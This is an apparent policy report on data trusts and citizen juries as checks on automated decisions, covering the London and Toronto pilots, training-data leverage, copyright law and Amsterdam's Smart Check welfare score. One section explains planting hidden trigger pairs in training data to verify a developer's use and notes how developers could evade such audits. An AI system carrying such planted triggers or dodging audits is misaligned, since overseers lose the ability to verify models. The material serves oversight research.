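*Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot*, a report by Burall, Lansdell and Prior for the charity Involve, describes two possible uses for a data trust. One was to collect better data on parking for coaches, electric cars and electric car clubs, so that more people would choose cleaner transport. The trust would have combined readings from parking sensors with commercially sensitive data from car clubs and charging-point suppliers. The other was in a block of council housing, where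 sensors would help monitor and control a shared heating system.

These two uses need different trustees. A car club mainly wants someone neutral who won't pass its figures to a rival. Tenants have more to lose because, as people interviewed for the pilot noted, energy readings can reveal when somebody is out. The borough was the tenants' landlord and might also have run the trust. Burall and colleagues left open whether the trust would belong to the borough, the Greater London Authority or both.

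The tenants could not have counted on a fiduciary duty either. The ODI defined a data trust as a legal structure with independent trustees who have binding responsibilities, but it said data trusts "are not legal trusts", although they borrow ideas from them. A tenant's protection would have depended on what the founders wrote into a contract or a company's rules, and on whether those terms let tenants sue.

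### A jury inside the trust

The ODI asked Involve to design how the trust would make decisions. The partners had not worked out either use in enough detail, so Burall and colleagues designed a general process for any trust that holds data about members of the public.

| Stage | Main decisions | How the public takes part | Estimated cost of public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The trust's purpose, its principles and the criteria for access to data | A mini-public informs a core group of stakeholders | £120,000 to £220,000 over 6 to 12 months |
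| Running | Who gets data, and whether the trust is meeting its aims | A standing panel of stakeholders and residents advises and reviews | £20,000 to £70,000 a year |
| Exceptional cases | Requests that stretch the criteria, or what happens if the trust fails | The panel reviews the case with expert help | £5,000 to £20,000 each time |

A citizen jury or a larger assembly could also report to the panel once the trust was running. With one exceptional case a year, this would cost between £245,000 and £670,000 over five years, not including the permanent staff the trust would also need. Public involvement alone could cost about as much as Smart Check did, which looks reasonable for a trust that supervises several important systems but hard to justify for one that supervises only parking sensors.

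Unlike an ordinary jury, the panel would remain in place to follow up its recommendations. The trust would also have to publish who had received data, for what purpose, and how it had dealt with complaints. But the trustees would make the decisions. Burall and colleagues suggested that the public might also have a veto, citing the SAIL databank, a Welsh collection of health and other records for research. Its consumer panel can block particular research proposals.

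They also warned that consulting people after making the key decisions would damage trust. Greenwich was already at some risk of this. It had concentrated on installing the technology, and it tended to ask residents questions such as where parking spaces should go, rather than whether they wanted sensors collecting data at all.

Trusts face a harder problem after they hand over data. Burall and colleagues asked what would follow if somebody used the data to justify closing a hospital. They thought a trust was unlikely to escape responsibility for the closure, but left the question for future pilots. The question matters a great deal for automated decisions. Suppose a council asks for housing data to "improve services" and later uses it to train a fraud score. Trustees who approved only the first use may not hear about the second until tenants complain.

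### Whom Londoners would trust

In March 2019, Involve held a workshop with 15 people whom a research company had recruited to reflect London's population. They accepted that sharing data could serve the public good, but wanted proof that it had done so. They were more wary of the heating sensors than the parking sensors because the heating sensors collected data inside people's homes. Some said insurance companies should never get the parking data.

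Participants did not trust existing institutions to run a data trust, and they trusted councils and government least. They cited poor performance and broken promises, and worried that the value of the data might corrupt the trustees. Yet they also wanted the people in charge to be competent, accountable and "voted in". These views are hard to reconcile, because residents already vote in their councillors. Londoners could elect separate trustees, but few would vote in an election for trustees of parking sensor data.

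Fifteen people are too few to represent London, and Burall and colleagues did not claim that they did. Involve had also required everyone to have a mobile phone and internet access at home, which excluded some of the people least likely to follow what a trust was doing. Still, the participants distrusted public trustees as well as technology companies. This is a warning to supporters of government-run trusts, who often assume that a public trustee would reassure people who distrust the companies.

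Burall and colleagues concluded that people would probably support a trust with a specific purpose more readily than one based on a place. Huq's plan combines the two, since it covers a whole city or state but attaches conditions to particular uses. The purpose of a trust that simply took charge of "Greenwich's data" would have been harder to explain.

### What London did next

The ODI gave London three pieces of advice, according to the minutes of a May meeting (Greater London Authority, *Smart London Board*, 2019). A data trust should have a clear purpose, its founders should understand everyone's incentives, and it should start small and prove that people need it. Board members also discussed how difficult it is for public bodies to sign data-sharing agreements with big technology companies. A trust with no power to compel those companies to share data would have the same difficulty.

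The ODI was more enthusiastic in its public summary, which reported "huge demand" for data trusts around the world and said that they give individuals and small organisations more say over data when dealing with larger organisations. The demand came from organisations looking for ways to share data, so it does not show that residents wanted a trust. The London pilot could not show that residents would gain more say either, because no trustee made a decision there. Jeni Tennison, the ODI's head, acknowledged that people still needed to learn how to monitor, audit and regulate data trusts, and asked for money for further pilots.

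London then took a different approach. The Greater London Authority's *Smarter London Together Roadmap 2018–21* (2021), a progress report to the mayor, mentions the pilot only as something the authority had been involved in. In November 2020, the city's Recovery Board agreed on principles for joining up data across London. Organisations would share data for specific purposes through a federated system, each keeping control of its own data instead of putting it all in one place.

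This became Data for London. Cities Today's *Why London is pivoting its data approach* reports that a governance board would give guidance on keeping data sharing useful, legal, ethical and secure, and that data owners would have more control. According to *What does the Data for London Library teach us about data*, an article from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, the service now includes a searchable library that helps people find out what data exists before they ask for it.

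A federated system avoids creating a single store that a hacker could steal or a government could search. But the "owners" whose control it protects are the organisations that hold the data. A rule that respects a London borough's control over its own files would not stop the borough from using them to score benefit claims.

### Sidewalk's proposal for Toronto

Toronto's trust began with a plan by Sidewalk Labs, Google's sister company, to build a neighbourhood with sensors throughout. In March 2017, Waterfront Toronto invited proposals for a 12-acre site called Quayside, and that October it signed an agreement with Sidewalk Labs. The federal, provincial and city governments had created Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation, to redevelop the port lands.

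The fullest account of what followed is by Teresa Scassa, a law professor who sat on Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel. *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing* (Scassa, 2020) describes a data plan that kept growing as people objected to it. At first, Sidewalk mainly promised to protect privacy by removing identifying details as soon as it collected data. Local technology firms feared that it would keep the data and the market to itself, so it agreed to let other companies collect data too. Because Sidewalk could not make privacy promises for those companies, it then needed rules that would apply to everyone in the neighbourhood.

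Sidewalk Labs proposed a Civic Data Trust in its *Digital Governance Proposals for DSAP Consultation* (2018). According to its *Digital Governance Breakout Session Worksheet*, an independent body would control any data that people could reasonably consider a public asset and make it publicly accessible. By June 2019, when Sidewalk published a master plan covering 190 acres instead of 12, the body had become the Urban Data Trust.

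As proposed, the trust would have had considerable power. Any company or public body that wanted to collect or use "urban data" in the area would first have to submit an assessment of the project's purpose, risks, benefits and likely effect on the community. The trust could then approve or reject the proposal. It would start as a non-profit organisation with a board of five, and later become a public or partly public agency under its own law. Sidewalk did not settle whether the trust would store the data itself or only set rules for the companies that did.

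### What counted as urban data

Sidewalk defined urban data by where it was collected. The category covered data from streets, parks, other places open to the public and some private buildings, where it is hard to ask people for consent. It left out "transaction data", which people provide when they use an app, website or service. The examples below come from the plan and from critics who tried to apply the definition.

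| Data | Category | Did it need the trust's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Security cameras in a parking garage | Urban | Yes |
| Cameras on a ride-sharing vehicle | Urban | Yes |
| The same vehicle's records of trips and payments | Transaction | No |
| A person's movements, recorded by a street camera | Urban | Yes |
| The same movements, recorded by a phone app | Transaction | No |

The last two rows show the problem most clearly, because a company that wanted to track people could avoid the trust by using an app instead of a camera. Sean McDonald, who writes about data trusts, complained that the more sensitive the data was, the more it would belong to the company that collected it. Sidewalk promised to apply the trust's guidelines to its own commercial products that used transaction data, but other companies had not.

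The exemption also covered information that people give to government services, so a program like Smart Check could have scored welfare applicants' forms without approval, as it could have under Cambridge's draft surveillance ordinance.

### The objections

Residents, campaigners and local firms opposed the project for many reasons, including surveillance, the storage of Canadians' data abroad and the suspicion that Sidewalk mostly wanted the land. In April 2019, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued Waterfront Toronto and all three governments. Critics of the data trust itself focused on whom it would serve and who could overrule it.

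*DSAP Preliminary Commentary and Questions* (2019) contains some of the sharpest comments. It collects the views of individual members of Waterfront Toronto's Digital Strategy Advisory Panel, not an agreed position. Only one of the five board seats was clearly for the people the data described, and at least three were for those who collect or use data. Members also questioned the word "trust", because the body would have no legal duty to serve its beneficiaries. A resident could not have sued the board for disloyalty if it favoured a company.

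Panel members doubted that contracts could give the trust authority over everyone who collects data in a city. Sidewalk and Waterfront Toronto could put the trust's rules in their own contracts, but many of these people have no contract with either. If the trust did have authority over them, it might interfere with free expression. Scassa notes that the category of urban data apparently included environmental data, so a residents' group that wanted to measure air pollution might have needed permission.

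The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario raised a more basic objection in *Sidewalk Labs’ Proposal* (2019), a letter to Waterfront Toronto. The commissioner called it inappropriate for the city to apply to a non-profit organisation for permission to use data, because Toronto's government had a democratic mandate and legal duties, some of which might require it to collect the data. The trust could also approve a project that the commissioner later found to be illegal.

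The letter also pointed out that nobody independent would oversee the trust in its first phase. A company could go to court over a rejected proposal, although that would be slow and expensive, but residents might have no recourse because they would not be parties to the contracts between the trust and the companies. The commissioner wanted elected governments to define the public interest, write the rules into law and give an independent agency the power to enforce them. This is close to the case for ordinary regulation, though the letter left room for a data trust with a proper legal basis.

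Sidewalk could reasonably reply that the existing law was weak. The commissioner agreed that Ontario's privacy laws were out of date and praised the company for trying to go beyond them. The trust might even have had stronger auditing and enforcement powers than the commissioner's office. But these gaps in the law are a much better argument for giving the office more power than for letting a company design its own supervisor.

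The way Sidewalk developed the plan made these problems worse. It held extensive consultations, but panel members felt it usually designed a solution first and asked people about it afterward. In *Civic Data Trusts*, Kariotis (2020) lists the lack of public participation and the failure to settle who the main beneficiary should be among the proposal's faults. Scassa traces much of the trouble to Sidewalk avoiding the question of who controlled which data. Many people assumed that data from the city's streets would belong to the city, but Sidewalk invented a new category of data without first settling the question.

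### How the Toronto trust ended

According to Waterfront Toronto's *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (2019), its agreement with Sidewalk would lapse on 31 October 2019 unless the two sides settled their main disputes. This gave Waterfront Toronto a strong bargaining position, and Sidewalk gave way on most of the disputes. Under Waterfront Toronto's *Overview of Realignment of MIDP Threshold Issue Resolution*, the project shrank back to 12 acres. Sidewalk dropped the Urban Data Trust, stopped using the term "urban data" and agreed to keep personal information in Canada. Waterfront Toronto would take charge of all privacy and data matters.

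A public body thus got control over the data plan, without owning any data or acting as a trustee, because a company needed its land. This supports ordinary public bargaining, but few cities have land to offer every company whose algorithm worries them.

It is less clear that residents got a better guardian. The Logic's *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto* describes a government body replacing an independent trust. But Waterfront Toronto was only indirectly accountable to voters, and the commissioner had asked for a clearer role for the elected city government. Waterfront Toronto also had a financial stake in the project, because it expected to sell the land at a market price, appraised at about $590 million, and the public sector would receive a share of revenue from products tested there. That gave it a reason to approve profitable products that collected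 too much data, which is the conflict of interest critics see in any government trustee. The terms required Sidewalk to obey privacy law and avoid harming marginalised groups, but they did not give residents a trustee who owed them loyalty.

Nobody found out how Waterfront Toronto would have used its new role. Sidewalk abandoned Quayside on 7 May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic, and Waterfront Toronto planned to look for another developer, according to StateScoop's *Sidewalk Labs pulls out of Toronto Quayside project*. Sidewalk had given up the data trust six months earlier, so the pandemic does not explain why the trust failed, though it may explain why nobody built the neighbourhood.

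The episode exposed a gap in Ontario law. When Sidewalk published its plan, a public body in the province could not simply hand the management of its data to an outside organisation with its own rules. Scassa reports that Ontario has since changed its law to allow bodies outside government to manage data from several sources. This removes one obstacle to a public data trust, but the law would still have to define whom the trust serves and who can challenge it.

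### Sharing data and restraining an algorithm

People use the term "data trust" for two jobs that can conflict. One is to get more data to people who can use it, and the other is to stop or change harmful uses, such as a scoring program that treats some applicants unfairly. A trustee who refuses a request for data fails at the first job, even if the refusal prevents harm.

The London pilot was almost entirely about sharing data. The ODI wanted to know whether a trust could increase access without losing people's confidence, so safeguards were meant to make sharing acceptable. The pilot included no decisions about algorithms and no discussion of what the heating controls should aim for, though tenants might have had strong views on whether lower bills mattered more than lower emissions.

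Barcelona, one of Huq's precedents, is also mainly an example of data sharing. Scassa credits its smart city strategy to an elected municipal government, an advantage over Toronto, where a company wrote the first draft. But Barcelona's contract clauses, like New York's rules for ride-hailing companies, only get data to the city, which is just the first step in Huq's plan.

Toronto's proposed trust came closer to restraining algorithms, because it could have refused a particular use of data. If a shop had wanted to run software on its cameras to predict which customers would steal, the board could have asked how this would affect people who were wrongly flagged, and rejected the plan. But the board was also supposed to make urban data widely available and balance the public interest against the need for innovation, and most of its members would have represented people who collect or use data.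 One panel member also asked whether the trust would check if approved projects had delivered their promised benefits. Without such checks, it would probably not have caught a bias that appeared only after launch, as Smart Check's did.

The SAIL databank's consumer panel is a more encouraging example because its members can block a proposal, whereas the juries on AI could only advise. But the SAIL panel reviews research, so a refusal stops a study. To block a fraud score, a panel would have to overrule a welfare office that wanted to save money and already held the files it needed.

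## Does control of data give control of algorithms?

A data trust can restrain an algorithm only if the developers need the trust's data and must follow its terms. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its own files, so it didn't need a trust's data. Companies that make chatbots seem more dependent on outside data, since their models learn from text that other people wrote.

### How much data a trust would have to withhold

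Kasy describes this dependence with Google DeepMind's formula for prediction error, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) after training more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

As before, L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, E is the error that no model can remove, and A and B are constants.

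If a developer loses data but keeps the model the same size, only the data term, B/D^0.28, changes. Losing half the data multiplies that term by 2^0.28, a rise of about 21%. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the calculation behind the 0.28 exponent had stopped too early. Their corrected exponent is about 0.366, so the data term rises faster as data is lost.

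| Data lost | Rise in the data term, original exponent | Rise in the data term, corrected exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 91% | 132% |

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Someone who had written a million of those tokens, enough for several long books, could raise the data term by only about 0.00002% by withdrawing them, which is too little for any company to negotiate over.

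A large trust might do better, but it would need to control most of the data. On the corrected figures, losing half of Chinchilla's data would raise its total error by only about 1%, because most of the error is irreducible. The developer could make up the loss with a model about 2.4 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so the larger model would need only about a fifth more computing to train, though it would also cost more to run. If the developer lost 90% of the data, no model would be large enough to make up the loss, because the added error would be greater than any reduction from increasing model size.

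The formula treats all tokens alike, so it understates the power of a specialised trust. A trust that held most of the world's writing on a rare disease would have little effect on a general chatbot but a large effect on a medical model.

### Training on less data

The formula also assumes that developers have plenty of fresh text and use each piece once, but many now train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which Kasy cites for the case where data is the limit, adapted the formula to repeated data. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything new, but the adapted formula implied that more repetition always helps.

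Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, tried to keep improving models trained on a fixed 100 million tokens. Under an earlier recipe, the error fell to 3.35 and then rose as they used more computing. They adjusted the training settings to the size of each run, trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With ten times the computing, the error fell below 3.20. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) likewise reports that simply repeating data or enlarging the model often brings diminishing returns, and that models with many of their connections removed use scarce data more efficiently.

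*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the largest reduction in data, which came from combining several such methods. With unlimited computing, the combination would match the paper's baseline using 5.17 times less data. If that held for the biggest models, a developer could lose 80% of its text and still train an equally good model, using much more computing power. This is far from certain, because the experiments used 200 million tokens, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla was trained on. The paper does predict that the reduction will persist with more data.

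Better methods don't remove a trust's leverage completely, because a rival with all the data can use them too. The threat to withhold data is strongest against one company whose competitors have accepted the trust's terms. If every developer refused the terms, none would lose customers to a rival with more data, and the trust would have much less leverage.

### Ways round a trust

Companies can most easily avoid a data trust's control by using copies of the data they already hold. Baron and colleagues cite an estimate that large language models' training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026. If that is about right, the leading companies already have most of what a trust for web data could offer them. A new trust would mainly control what people write from now on, and any private data that a government ordered companies to hand over.

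A data trust has more power when its data goes out of date. A navigation app cannot direct drivers with last year's traffic, so a company that lost access to current location data would notice the same day. Huq's proposed trust over residents' location data could therefore keep enforcing its terms by threatening to cut off the supply. A trust over web pages would be weaker, because a finished language model keeps working without the text it learned from.

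A developer could also train its model abroad. Chan and colleagues expect that a government could take over only its own citizens' user data, and copies of the public web exist everywhere. A country could respond by requiring a licence to sell a model there, wherever the developer trained it. That might work for the United States or the European Union, but a developer could stay out of a small market.

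Model-generated text is a more serious threat to a trust, though so far it mostly extends the supply of human writing. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of ordinary and model-generated text. Training only on web text rephrased by a model worked no better than training on ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same error five to ten times faster. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch gave notably worse results.

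In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite web pages as maths problems, tables, lists of questions and answers, and tutorials. They trained new models on the results and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Training on the best ordinary web collection gave an average of 13.8.

| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
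|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Original text helped in every format, but hardly at all with maths problems. Rewriting also made poor pages useful. A model trained half on good pages and half on rewritten poor ones scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for a model trained on good pages alone. A trust that held only the best writing would therefore have less power than its collection suggests. Still, all the rewritten text came from somebody's web page, so a licence that covered rewritten versions would preserve some of the trust's claim. Enforcing that licence would be hard, because a rewritten page may look nothing like the original.

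The last substitute, reinforcement learning, needs much less human writing. A developer lets a model try a task many times and strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. A computer can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on code, so nobody has to write an example of each solution. Kasy gives the extreme case of Go and chess, where programs generated vast numbers of games by playing against themselves.

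### Whether scarce data has held AI back

In August 2025, Kasy expected limited data to hold AI back. He acknowledged that models had improved through training on maths and coding problems and through using more computing power when answering questions, but he thought these methods could not overcome that limit.

The shortage of new text has not stopped AI models from improving at mathematics and programming. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A data trust that relied on the shortage for bargaining power would therefore have overestimated its position. The models were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, but their developers already have that.

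Kasy's argument holds up better for predictions about people, because no program can check today whether a defendant will reoffend or a job-seeker will find work. Someone has to wait and record what happens. He notes that reliable genetic predictions may need more genomes than there are living people, and that the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis in the United States happened only once, which limits what can be learned from it. He also thinks data about individuals matter most for the disputed uses of AI. A trust might therefore have more influence over a lender that scores borrowers than over a company that sells a chatbot, as long as the lender could not get the same records directly from its customers.

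### Checking what a developer trained on

Even a developer that needs a trust's data may secretly add other data or ignore the licence. Chan and colleagues want to verify that the developer used the trust's data, that it used nothing else, and that the model it sells is the one the trust examined.

The first check relies on pairs of inputs and answers that the trust would hide in its data. Researchers had already made an image model produce a chosen caption by changing 0.01% of its training data. The pairs would have to be hard to find, work after a single pass through the data, almost never appear in other models and not harm the model's performance.

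A developer could pass this test by secretly adding its own data to the trust's. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust might notice if a model performed better than the scaling law predicts for the data the developer had requested. This check was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now, because a model may also beat the old formula if its developer used newer methods for training on less data.

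To show that it used no other data, the developer would save copies of the model throughout training and record which data it used between each copy and the next. The trust would check that the first copy was random, then rerun some of the steps and compare the results. Suppose there are 1,000 steps and the trust reruns 50 at random. If the developer used forbidden data in 100 of them, the trust has a better than 99% chance of rerunning at least one of those 100. If the developer used it in only 10, the chance falls to about 40%.

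A developer would gain little by hiding a small amount of ordinary text, but a small set of valuable records could be worth hiding. A developer might also forge the saved copies of the model. Chan and colleagues say that no method of choosing which training steps to rerun has a formal security guarantee. Rerunning them all would take as much computing as training the model again.

The final check is the weakest. If the developer rents its computers, the trust could give the computers' owner a digital fingerprint of the approved model, and the owner would refuse to run any other. If the developer has its own computers, the trust could put unusual questions to the public version and compare its answers with the approved model's. This requires a copy of the approved model, which the developer may not want to share. Chan and colleagues admit that without a copy, the trust could do little. Developers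 also update their models often, and each update would need another check.

These methods would probably catch a careless company that had agreed to cooperate, but they are not enough against one determined to evade them. A trust would also need ordinary powers of investigation, such as the right to inspect records and question staff. A regulator with those powers could enforce rules on AI without holding any data.

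### What would make a developer agree

Chan and colleagues count on a compulsory licence or a voluntary label, and also on the convenience of clean, well-documented data. The label would work only if enough customers noticed it and paid extra for it, which nobody has tested. The convenience would appeal mostly to smaller developers, since the largest already have staff to collect and clean data.

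The trust could also protect developers from lawsuits if it had the power to license web pages. Most pages come with no licence, so their authors keep all rights by default. But this protection is worth paying for only if training without permission is illegal, and American courts have not decided whether it is.

### The law on training data in 2026

The dispute is mainly about fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Williams (2026) described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* on 5 November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that two June 2025 decisions, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, depended on their particular facts. The judge in the Anthropic case considered training on books separately from keeping a library of pirated copies. According to Mills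 (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, that case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, approved in July 2026.

The first appeal ruling, on 29 September 2026, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on thousands of summaries of points of law from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' competing service. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected Ross's fair use defence, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The search engine did not generate new text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case. Lawyers expect others to test how far the reasoning extends. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked the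 full court to reconsider.

One part of the lower court's 2025 decision could help a data trust. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the judge counted harm to a "potential market for AI training data" against Ross, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data that way itself. On that reasoning, a trust that sold licences would strengthen the case against developers who trained without a licence, because its sales would make that market easier to prove. The trust would still need rights over the works, either from their owners or under a new law.

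Copyright would help a trust over personal data much less, because it does not protect facts such as a record of someone's journeys. Even if authors won these American cases completely, a city would gain no claim to its residents' location histories. The cases also do not decide the matter in Europe, where member states want to let companies train on personal data without consent in some circumstances.

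### When the government already has the data

A welfare office does not have to bargain for data, because it already has its claimants' files and people who need the benefit must keep giving it more. A data trust could not have threatened to withhold the records of Amsterdam's 3,400 past investigations unless a law had first taken them out of the city's control.

Withholding data could even hurt the people it was supposed to protect. A company whose product gets worse may lose customers, but claimants cannot take their claims to another welfare office. Suppose parents withdrew their files in protest because a program like Smart Check kept wrongly flagging them. If the office went on using the program, it would be trained on fewer parents' cases and might make even more mistakes about them. The protest would work only if a rule required the office to stop using a program that became less accurate,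 and that rule would govern the program rather than the data.

The difficulty with a public agency is therefore getting it to restrain itself, and a government-run trust would leave the city supervising itself. Chan and colleagues would make their trust as independent as a central bank, but that independence would be harder to achieve with welfare files. Staff use the files every day to pay benefits, so an independent trustee could not withhold them. The trustee could only forbid staff to use them for scoring, and would need some way to check whether staff had obeyed.

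Control of data matters more when an agency wants records it does not have. A fraud program that relied on bank or electricity records would need other organisations to supply them, so a legal ban on the transfer could stop the program. A city also has some leverage over a software company that wants public files to improve its product, because the city can write conditions into the contract. Neither measure would have restrained Smart Check. That would have required someone outside the welfare office to have the power to forbid the program, whoever held the data.

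## What it would take to run both for automated public decisions

Suppose a law let residents forbid a program like Smart Check, with a citizen jury setting the terms and a public data trust enforcing them. The jury and the trust would have to fit their work around that of a welfare office that buys software, changes it and pays people every week.

### One fraud score, from purchase to appeal

| Stage | What a jury could decide | What a data trust could do | What someone else must do |
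|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Whether to buy a program or hire more caseworkers | Refuse files to a supplier that forbids audits | Test the supplier's claims |
| Objective | What to look for, and which kind of fairness matters most | Permit data for that objective only | Turn the choice into working software |
| Release of data | Which records are too private or unreliable to use | Release, withhold or attach conditions | Look for past investigators' prejudices in the files |
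| Launch | How many wrongful investigations are acceptable | Hold back live applications until tests are complete | Make sure that the scores mean what they seem to |
| Monitoring | How large a gap between groups should stop the program | Demand error counts and withdraw permission | Count the errors |
| Retraining | Which changes need a new verdict | Refuse data for a new version | Test every version |
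| Appeals | Whether payments continue during an appeal | Give applicants a record of the data used | Correct one person's wrongful stop within days |

A jury can have the most influence when a government is deciding what to buy, if it has real alternatives to compare. Data Justice Lab's *Advancing civic participation in algorithmic decision-making*, a guidebook for officials, describes how 18 residents of the Forest of Dean, an English district, spent five days choosing among three hospital sites. The local health service adopted their choice. The guidebook also suggests letting residents control purchases of data systems, with a non-technological option on the list. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 but first presented it to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, when dropping it would have meant discarding two years of work.

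The objective is harder, because definitions of fairness sound alike until someone puts numbers on them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for Smart Check's first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
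| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, where Dutch applicants did worse. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged. A jury might have preferred to equalise the share flagged among those with nothing to investigate, since that is the risk an honest applicant runs. It could not have had both. If p is the proportion of a group whose applications merit investigation, then:

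share of all applicants wrongly flagged = (1 − p) × share flagged among those with nothing to investigate

In these figures, p is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Because p differs, equalising one measure leaves the other unequal, unless the program never flags an honest person. But p comes from investigators' judgements, so jurors should also ask whether investigators were stricter with non-Dutch applicants.

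According to the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, Smart Check took address and housing details from the population register and the rest of its data from the welfare department's own records. A trustee could have released the department's records and refused the housing details. But more than half of the old investigations were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, and withholding data would not have fixed that mismatch.

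That mismatch mattered at launch, because Smart Check flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. Suppose half the training cases merited investigation but only 7% of new applications did, and nothing else differed. The real odds behind a score of 0.56 would then be:

(0.56 / 0.44) × (7 / 93) ≈ 0.096

A threshold of 0.56 corresponded to a probability of about 9%. Jurors who chose 0.56 because they thought a wrongful investigation was slightly worse than a missed error would have got a program that treated a missed error as about ten times worse than a wrongful investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the real threshold was too low. Engineers could easily have raised it, but jurors would have needed someone to tell them that 0.56 did not mean a 56% probability.

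Jurors could help with monitoring by setting conditions in advance. During the pilot, the program completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. A jury could have required caseworkers to keep screening a random tenth of applications, and a trustee could have made that a condition of access to live data. The trustee could also have checked the results the way the journalists did. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real files and released only totals. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and the journalists had to take its figures on trust, so a trustee would need the power to send in a statistician.

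A data trust may not get a chance to review a retrained model, because retraining doesn't always require new data. Amsterdam corrected its first model by giving some old cases more weight than others, using files it already had. The correction closed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. A trustee who had released the files for "a fraud score" would have had no say in this. Staff can also change the threshold without using any training data. The trustee's permission would therefore have to cover one tested version at one threshold, and expire when staff changed either.

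Someone whose benefits have been stopped and whose rent is due on Friday needs an official who can restart the payment that week, and a court if the official refuses. Juries and trustees work too slowly for this. Claimants also need a say before a program starts, even if they can appeal its decisions later. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI. People who did not receive benefits overestimated that trust, even when the researchers rewarded realistic answers. A jury without claimants could therefore approve a program, mistakenly believing that claimants would accept it.

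### Consent assemblies

The most developed plan for letting a mini-public decide on the use of data comes from Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*. They want to replace the consent notices on websites, which few people read, with "consent assemblies" that decide for a whole population. An assembly would work as follows:

1. A company or regulator submits a written request that describes the proposed use of data, the reason for it and its likely effects.
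2. A neutral organiser, such as a data protection authority, chooses members by lottery. It balances their attitudes to privacy as well as their age and background, and may hold separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns.
3. Members hear from companies, lawyers, engineers and campaigners, then deliberate and, ideally, negotiate terms.
4. They accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. Only recommendations with at least 75% support go forward.
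5. A new assembly, with new members, meets when the technology or the law changes.

Each assembly would consider one purpose for using data, such as advertising, because running a separate assembly for every company would be unmanageable. Kyi and colleagues illustrate the plan with two invented cases. In one, members let websites collect data to improve their design, but not to run advertising experiments or make pages addictive. In the other, members refuse to let platforms sell users' old photographs to a company training an image generator, because users could not have foreseen that use when they uploaded the photographs. An outside expert on mini-publics reviewed both cases, but nobody has yet run such an assembly, so the outcomes are not evidence of what real members would decide.

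The plan also lacks the legal authority it needs. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and freely given, and Kyi and colleagues admit that a group decision may not be specific enough. They suggest writing assemblies' decisions into codes of conduct under Article 40, monitored under Article 41, and perhaps one day adding these decisions to the GDPR's legal grounds for using data. Until then, a company or regulator could depart from a recommendation if it explained why.

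This route would not cover a welfare office. Public bodies seldom rely on consent, because the GDPR lets them use data to carry out their official tasks. Article 41 also expressly excludes processing by public authorities. Overseeing a city's fraud score in this way would require a separate law.

Kyi and colleagues name three drawbacks: individuals lose some control, replacing consent notices would take a long time, and companies might manipulate the assemblies. To address the loss of control, they propose letting people opt out. That is reasonable for website tracking but would defeat a fraud check, since people hiding income would be the first to opt out. An assembly's verdict on a fraud score would therefore have to cover everyone, which makes it more important that claimants have seats. To guard against manipulation, a national regulator should organise the assembly, because the city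 has the most to gain from its own program.

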